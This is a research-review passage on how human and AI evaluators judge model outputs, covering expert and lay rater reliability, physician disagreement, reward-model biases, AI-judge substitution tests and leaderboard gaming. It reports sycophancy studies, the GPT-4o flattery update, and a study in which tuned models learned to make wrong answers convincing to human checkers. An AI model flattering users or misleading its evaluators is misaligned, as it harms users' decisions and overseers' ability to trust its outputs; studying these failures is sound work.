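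### Facts and code

GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, provides the best-known measurement of the gap between specialists and other clever people. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely.

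The gap is large partly because the question writers set out to make it large, so it is weak evidence of how non-specialists would do on ordinary questions. GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, was certain to show a gap because it includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Judging an answer is also different from answering a question, since a rater can sometimes spot a flaw in a solution without being able to produce a better one.

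Still, raters do meet questions like these. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, reports that for some of its prompts, non-specialists can't easily tell which answer is better.

Programming experience helps less than one might expect. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a function's result is correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If half of all assertions were wrong, only 59% of the ones these programmers approved would be correct.

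For a function that returned the items two lists had in common, the faulty assertion rejected some correct results when the first list contained duplicates. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. A hurried senior developer may therefore be no better than a careful junior one.

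Everyone in that experiment could read Python, so it didn't test raters who can't. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025), 32 students on an introductory course struggled to understand code written by a language model and to judge whether it was correct. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a small study that used proof tools to establish whether each fix worked, found that expert programmers could often tell when a model had made up a fix, while novices were at serious risk of being misled. These results are compatible if raters need a certain level of competence but further years of experience add little on short, self-contained tasks.

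Developers also can't rely on people to say whether they are experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers asked people whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in the English language scored 68.5%, and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Local students scored 80.8%, even though English was their second language and the crowdworkers' first. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform didn't make clear that "expertise" meant expertise in linguistics.

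Raters need much less expertise when they have a reliable answer to compare with. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers marked a language model's answers to legal questions using the official answers and relevant documents. They considered specialised legal knowledge unnecessary for the task. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Two lawyers in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reached 0.87 on a similar statistic when they marked legal reasoning against a detailed list of issues. The tasks were different, so the figures don't show that non-lawyers are as good as lawyers, but they suggest that a developer may need legal expertise mainly to write the answer or the list, and less to apply it.

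### Advice for a particular person

Advice can be bad even if every statement in it is true. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives the example of an alcoholic who asks a chatbot how to stop drinking and gets no warning that withdrawal can be physically dangerous. In another, a parent asks about a child's fever, and the chatbot doesn't mention that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. A lay rater could find either answer clear, kind and accurate.

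HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, gets around this by having physicians write the rubric for each health question. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to score the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. Missing content accounted for 89% of the points the summaries lost on accuracy and completeness, and stated errors for 11%. A general check found nothing factually incorrect in 93.4% of the summaries. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the summaries made at least one such claim, including some that had passed the general check. One of the claims was that a patient taking a drug that can become toxic within days should have blood tests every two weeks, which sounds cautious to a rater who doesn't know the drug.

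Legal training seems to help in a similar way. In *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight students of other subjects read about a real civil case for two minutes, then wrote a request for legal advice from memory. Their requests were of similar length, but the law students included 87% of the details that mattered to the dispute, while the others included 68%. The students weren't rating advice, but someone who doesn't realise a fact matters is also unlikely to notice when advice ignores it.

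Studies that directly compare experts with lay raters in medicine are small, and the two groups often answer different questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same 90 answers, which three leading chatbots had given to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and found clear differences between the chatbots. The lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice, and scored all three chatbots about equally. The physicians may have noticed faults that the lay people missed, or the chatbots may have been equally easy to understand. Having both groups answer every question would have shown which explanation was right.

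The pattern is similar in *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*. Experts gave ChatGPT's answers an average accuracy score of 4.3 in two scenarios and 3.7 in another. The ten patients considered every answer trustworthy, including those in the lower-scoring scenario. In an earlier legal experiment, *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers' advice. Willingness to act helps show how advice comes across, but it doesn't show whether the advice is sound.

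### Offence, fairness and tone

On questions of value, lawyers and lay people can disagree without either being mistaken. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) uses a survey that asked lay people and legal professionals from elite law schools the same questions about contracts. Lay people thought that hidden fees were unfair and that customers had only partly consented to them, but that courts would enforce them anyway. The professionals' view was more sceptical and informed by legal doctrine. Most of the eight language models tested gave answers closer to the lay people's.

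A developer should probably trust the lawyers on whether a court would enforce the fee, since that is a prediction about courts. But a law degree doesn't give anyone the final word on whether the fee is fair. Lay people are the better source on what an ordinary customer understood when agreeing to the contract.

Experts can also disagree about tone. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the researchers judged how empathetic people were in written conversations, using the same criteria as crowdworkers. One was a communications professor who had led hundreds of workshops on the subject. The three still had reasonable disagreements, so the researchers argue against treating expert labels as the truth. Instead, they compare how closely crowdworkers or language models agree with the experts to how closely the experts agree with each other.

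Experts can still tell other raters facts they need, for instance that an innocent-looking phrase is a coded slur. Once everyone knows what the phrase means, any remaining disagreement about whether a chatbot should repeat it is about values. Google's safety experts labelled as unsafe some DICES conversations that most raters considered safe. The labels alone can't show whether the experts knew of risks the raters had missed or took a stricter view of what counts as harm.

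### How often physicians agree

HealthBench also provides the largest body of evidence here on how consistently experts judge AI outputs. Of the 262 physicians OpenAI used, 186 helped check the grading. In each case, a physician read a health conversation, a model's response and one criterion, then decided whether the response met the criterion. The physicians made 60,896 judgements of 29,511 cases, nearly always with two physicians per case.

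Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Much of the 77.5% agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. Two people who answered "met" at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases. By this rough calculation, the physicians' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI's own figures for agreement between physicians run from 55% to 75%. These are probably lower because the statistic used gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common ones.

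Consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained another 15.8%, and the remaining 82% depended on the particular case or on chance. Leaving out the seven most unusual physicians' votes reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points, so little of it came from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Judging within one's own specialty made no detectable difference, though the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had rated.

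Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, but on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. The latter rate was almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. A developer could reduce some disagreement by giving raters fuller cases, although missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how many disagreements were lasting. In older research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

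Other experts also disagree most when the material is hard. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between subject specialists fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed about the label. These are the cases a developer would want to send to a specialist. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats such disagreement as something to study rather than an error to remove from the data.

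A low agreement score can also be misleading. Clinicians who rated a language model's answers to emergency-care questions for *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* had agreement scores between −0.18 and 0.05, no better than chance. But they approved of most of the answers, and this kind of statistic drops towards zero when the answers differ little in quality, even if raters give similar scores.

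### What experts cost and what they miss

There may not be enough experts to have several judge each output, which is the obvious response to disagreement. The study with the examples about alcohol and fever had fifteen physicians, enough for only one to judge each question. Experts are also expensive. The top rate that Mercor offered a dermatologist would pay for more than fifteen general raters at GlobalLogic, who started at $16 an hour, according to Guardian reporting quoted by Casilli.

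Fifteen lay raters are sometimes a good substitute for an expert. If each has a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers, and they err independently, the majority will be right 79% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 21% of the time, which is worse than asking one rater. That could happen with the young baby's fever if few people outside medicine know that it is an emergency.

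Experts can also misjudge how much explanation other people need. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. On a length scale where 3 was ideal, physicians' answers scored 2.4 (too short) and a language model's scored 3.4 (slightly too long). The patients also rated the physicians' answers lower for completeness, 3.4 against 4.5. Although patients can't recognize every medical omission, they know when an answer leaves them with questions. Afolabi and colleagues found that the ChatGPT answers physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. A physician-only panel might reward such answers without noticing that difficulty.

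### Dividing the work

One solution is to ask each group only about what it can judge. Trapp, Schmidt-Hegemann and colleagues (2025), in *Patient- and clinician-based evaluation of large language models for patient education*, tested chatbots' answers to six common questions about radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Five radiation oncologists rated the answers for relevance, correctness and completeness. Thirty-five patients rated ChatGPT-4's answers, mainly for clarity and trustworthiness.

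ChatGPT-4's German text was suited mainly to academics according to a standard readability score, but 94% of the patients found it easy to understand. They had finished radiotherapy three months earlier, though, so they already knew much of the vocabulary. Newly diagnosed patients, who are the most likely to ask these questions, might have struggled.

The patients were less useful for judging accuracy. When asked, 89% agreed that the information was accurate and relevant. One of the five oncologists marked an answer as incorrect because it implied that doctors implant markers in the prostate mainly for one type of radiotherapy. The other four did not mark it as incorrect, so even when patients and experts divide the evaluation, it needs more than one expert.

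*User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* divided the work similarly. Three physiotherapists judged clinical content, and 224 other people evaluated the same two responses. The physiotherapists agreed well with each other and preferred the AI's response, but it was about 290 words long, while the human's was about 55. Because the study used only one response from each source, it can't separate the effect of length from that of who wrote the response.

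A developer can also save experts' time by sending them only the prompts that need them. Google's old rule did this by letting contractors skip what they couldn't judge and leave it for someone else. But such a rule depends on raters recognising the limits of their knowledge. The programmers Kaufman and Murali tested were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so many of them would have had no reason to skip. It would be safer to have someone who knows the subject sort the prompts first, or to mix in questions with known answers to find out where each rater is reliable.

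Even after dividing the work between experts and lay raters, the developer must decide how much accuracy to trade for clarity. When Trapp and colleagues asked a newer version of ChatGPT to use simpler language, the readability score of its answers rose from 24 to 44. But simplifying an answer can remove a warning or an exception, so experts need to check the simplified version as well as the original.

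## What do models learn when evaluators can be pleased or misled?

Preference tuning works because evaluators usually approve of the better answer. But if they approve of a bad answer more often than a good one, tuning teaches the model to give the bad answer, even if every evaluator is honest and trying hard.

Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with a wrong one. The rater spots the error 30% of the time and then picks the correct answer. The other 70% of the time, the rater judges by how the answers read. If they read equally well, the wrong answer wins half of those cases, or 35% of all comparisons. If the wrong answer is more confident and polished, it might win 80% of those cases, or 56% of all comparisons. The table applies the formulas from the earlier joke example to a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, with a weak penalty for straying from that starting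 point (β of 0.1).

| Rater spots the error | Wrong answer wins when the rater misses the error | Wrong answer wins overall | Tuned model gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 80% | 56% | 92% |
| 40% | 80% | 48% | 31% |

A rater who misses most errors can therefore still train a model to avoid mistakes that look no better than the truth. But when a mistake looks better than the truth, the rater in this example has to spot it more than 37.5% of the time for the correct answer to come out ahead. A majority vote among more raters of the same kind wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help with a common misconception.

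### Agreeable answers

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what the user or evaluator wants to hear rather than what is accurate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user responded to an answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The chatbots also gave an argument more favourable feedback if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

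Developers have long since replaced those chatbots, but the researchers also looked for a cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71% of new comparisons, about as often as a large reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

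In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply to a user who stated one. The first corrected the user without explanation, the second corrected the user and explained why, and the third agreed persuasively. They made the third as convincing as possible by generating 4,096 candidates and picking the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above the unexplained correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each pair. They tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

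Good writing probably misled the crowdworkers on subjects they didn't know. The agreeable replies weren't flattering them, because they weren't the people who held the misconceptions. The 95% figure also compares the best of thousands of persuasive replies with a correction that has no explanation, so it partly reflects a dislike of unexplained answers.

Tuning had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two kinds decreased when the researchers generated up to 32 replies and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and demonstrations probably contributed to it.

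*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Meta, finds a weaker preference for agreement. The researchers point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of test items. The researchers applied it to Anthropic's 2022 data, Community Alignment, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models.

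| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters in Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, compared with 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this agreement was appropriate. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the more agreeable response had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 3-point advantage in Anthropic's data, but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

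Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That seems right, but a weak preference can still be harmful. If two replies were otherwise equal and raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, tuning with a β of 0.1 would make the model give the agreeable reply 97% of the time. In practice, replies also differ in other ways that raters care about. The study can't show that Community Alignment's raters were less susceptible to flattery, because they saw different replies and had different instructions.

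Some sycophancy arises after training. In one study of 14 models, putting a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Raters can't correct this if they never see replies to prompts that include such a description.

### Confidence, length and jargon

Raters also respond to style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers checked outputs for ten kinds of error and another scored the same outputs for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because finding them takes more work.

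The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and themselves checked a sample of the answers. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them when the tone was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Across all outputs, the correlation between assertiveness and quality scores was 0.68.

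The researchers used their own labels as the correct answers here, and acknowledge that these labels weren't strictly unbiased. Their evidence that tuning makes models more assertive is weaker still. Llama 2 was the only model in the comparison trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. It sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores, but it also differed from them in many other ways.

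Reward models can exaggerate the tastes of the people they learn from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they were longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, but otherwise as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four open reward models and three commercial AI judges.

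The models disagreed with the human majority 39% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The AI judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Lists were an exception, since both the reward models and people nearly always preferred them.

The researchers looked for the source of these biases in a sample of the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses contained a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The reward models' preference for jargon was much stronger than this small imbalance, which suggests that they had turned a slight tendency into a general rule. This is only a correlation, but Bharadwaj and colleagues also added training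 examples in which the padded or flattering version lost. That reduced the conflict with human majorities only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Choosing better raters might not remove the rest either, if the exaggeration happens after they have finished rating.

### Errors that are harder to catch

In the opening example, the rater's ability to spot errors stayed the same, but tuning could also make errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models.

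In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after tuning, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct decisions.

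For the reading task, the researchers tuned the model once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and once with another trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study typically ran only two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
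|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. In the second row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They don't seem to have tried less hard, since the students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds, against 540).

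Before tuning, the reading model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves; afterwards they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The tuned programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untuned model's version passed 58% of the full set but was easier to recognise as wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people much less often.

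Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary tuning. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that it cut the passages to a small fraction of their length during training. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models had no access to the passages. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but has almost no way to learn to answer correctly.

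They repeated the training based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time using full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning, and tuning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't become accurate, but may not explain everything that went wrong in the original training. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and a tight limit on length may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read.

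Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it isn't clear whether people would catch more of the newer model's mistakes. People in the original study did accept more wrong answers after tuning, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary tuning was responsible. The original study is better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its reward model has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Something similar could happen when developers train on judgements from raters who can't check the answers.

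### The GPT-4o update

Users evaluate models too, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. They know what they meant to ask, which a hired rater has to guess. But they are often judging advice about their own decisions or comments on their own work, so flattery can affect them more directly.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions in response. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

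The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also had evidence that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases.

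Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, the results suggested that people liked the new version.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model thought that its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and they didn't specifically report sycophancy.

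OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

This is the clearest real case of users' approval misleading a developer, but it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The trial had the same weakness as the new reward because both relied on what users liked. A developer that uses users' approval for both training and testing will probably miss whatever users wrongly approve of.

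The testers could notice that something was off without being more perceptive than the users, because they spent a long time with the model, while a user who clicks thumbs up is usually reacting to one reply. A compliment that seems pleasant at first can seem suspicious by the tenth time. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people get tired of flattery, but not much when they stay happy with bad advice.

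### What flattery does to the people who rate it

Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that sycophancy can erode people's trust in a model as well as reinforce false or harmful beliefs. A randomised study by María Victoria Carro found that sycophancy made people trust an assistant less, even when they could check its answers. But in 2026 research that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite, Cheng and others found that preferred responses in four datasets were slightly more often socially sycophantic (too quick to validate the user, for example) than rejected ones. Both results could be right if people are put off by flattery they recognise but not by flattery they mistake for good judgement, though neither study establishes that.

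If flattering advice makes users more certain that they were right, it also changes the standard by which they rate the advice. Someone who is wrongly told that a friend was to blame for a quarrel may sincerely give the answer a high score. Asking the same person again a month later might not reveal the error, especially if the two have stopped speaking. To detect this harm, a developer would need to look at what happened to users as well as how they rated the answer.

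Warmth is a related problem because people reasonably value it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe work by Ibrahim and others showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If Project Lily's raters reward warmth more consistently than they mark down flattery, the model could become more flattering even though the guidelines forbid it.

### Public votes and leaderboards

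Chatbot Arena turns users' preferences into a public ranking. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes it, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one, and the votes give each model a score. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a favourite company, and the prompts come from real users. But developers can fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

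*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raised a different objection, that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It reports that one developer tested 27 private versions. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival. The researchers also entered models on the real site and found that submitting several versions could improve a developer's ranking even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

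In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and said it planned improvements, but disputed several claims. It said that any developer could submit as many public and private versions as the site had room for, and that large companies naturally submitted more. It also argued that identical models got scores within the expected margin of error, such as 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18 to 22).

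Both sides are partly right about the scores. A margin of error describes one score, and a developer that publishes the highest of many scores will tend to pick one that chance has inflated. If ±27 is a 95% margin, the best of ten identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. That is a real advantage in a close ranking, but most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences between the versions, including how well they please voters.

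Choosing the best of ten versions by public vote works much like generating ten replies and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. It favours whatever voters like, including things they would reject if they checked more carefully, and dishonest voters or raters can corrupt the results further. Equal access to private testing would make the competition fairer between companies, but the winner would still be whichever version voters liked most. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, so a version that told such users they were right would have had an advantage.

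## Can AI systems assist or replace human evaluators?

An AI judge costs pennies per answer and doesn't tire of reading long ones. But the commercial AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers more often than people did. A developer that replaces human evaluators with a model gets different errors, and has to find out whether they are worse for the task.

### How one model's verdicts train another

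The best-known method comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). Anthropic wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without collecting human labels for harm, so it wrote a short list of principles, which it called a constitution.

1. The model answers, criticises its own answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
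2. The retrained model produces two new answers to the prompt.
3. An AI judge reads the prompt, both answers and a principle, and gives the probability that the first answer fits the principle better.
4. The developer trains a reward model on these verdicts in place of raters' comparisons, then tunes the language model as usual.

Constitutional AI replaced only the harm labels, and people still compared responses for helpfulness. Anthropic hoped the method would make supervision easier to scale and the model less evasive. It also wanted the rules to be visible and quick to change. To add a rule about medical advice, for example, the developer can edit a sentence in the constitution and run the AI judge again, instead of writing new guidelines for human raters and having them do another round of rating.

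People still write the principles (or ask the public to), choose the judging model and decide how to check its verdicts. The weak judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues illustrates how much the choice of model matters. When raters secretly use a chatbot, they make that choice instead of the developer.

### A test for replacing people

An AI judge that agrees with the majority of raters 70% of the time could be poor or excellent, depending on how often individual raters agree with the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the AI judge with each rater in turn. Their test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 rated examples.

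1. Set aside one person's ratings.
2. For each example, check whether the AI judge's rating or that person's rating is closer to everybody else's.
3. Calculate how often the AI judge is at least as close as the person, and how often the person is at least as close as the AI judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the AI judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of using AI.
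5. Repeat this for every person. The AI judge passes if it beats at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose the AI judge is closer on 18 of 100 examples, the person is closer on 22, and they tie on 60. Counting ties for both, the AI judge scores 78% and the person scores 82%. With an allowance of 20 percentage points, the AI judge wins by a statistically significant margin, although the person did slightly better. With an allowance of 10 points, it doesn't win. Calderon and colleagues used 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more to replace. The test is therefore most lenient when the people being replaced know the most, so a hospital might reasonably choose a smaller allowance.

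The researchers tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a simple prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them. Giving the models four worked examples helped in most cases, and at least one model then passed on a ninth dataset, which involved rating summaries. No model passed on the tenth, in which experts compared two conversations between a user and a chatbot. This was the task most like preference tuning. Results also varied within a dataset. When assessing photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

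A model that passes the test represents the group's ratings about as well as a typical member does, but the group may still be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for ratings in categories, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. If 60% of raters consider every joke in a set harmless and 40% consider every one offensive, that judge calls them all harmless and gets a perfect score. If a developer replaced its whole panel with this judge, the ratings would no longer include the minority's view.

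### Newer models and smaller groups

The original test requires the same few people to rate every item, which rarely happens in large rating projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the AI judge's rating, and measures whether the three still agree as well as before. By default, the test allows disagreement to grow by a tenth, so if human agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.60, it may fall as low as 0.56 after the replacement.

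The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, which gave 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the default prompting method, models passed in 71 combinations (35%). When the best of up to five prompting methods was counted for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure somewhat overstates performance, because more attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method, but no model passed on the datasets about persuasion, loneliness or hate speech.

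One dataset of photographs also had correct labels, so the researchers could check the test against them. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing the test means much less when people barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only if chance-corrected agreement is at least 0.2, since a judge that answers at random can start to pass when agreement is below 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. For those tasks, a developer could show that an AI judge is a fair substitute for a person without showing that either provides useful information.

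The test can also miss a poor match with a minority of raters. On the DICES safety conversations, four models passed when the researchers drew ratings from everybody. The researchers then repeated the test for each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed for every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed for Latinx raters, though that group is small.

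### Clinicians and AI judges in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with local experts in a setting that few developers' panels cover. Local clinicians and five language models answered 524 clinical questions from Rwandan community health workers. Six other Rwandan clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores that differed by more than a point. Five AI judges scored the same answers using the same criteria and four worked examples.

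An AI judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The last two columns of the table show how the odds of a higher score changed with an answer's length and source. A value of 1 means no effect, and a value of 2 means the odds doubled, which would raise a 50% chance of a higher score to 67%.

| Evaluator | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Strictness compared with clinicians | Odds for a longer answer | Odds for an answer from its own family |
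|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Similar overall | 2.57 | Not reported |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient | 3.38 | 1.66 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient | 1.98 | 1.05 |
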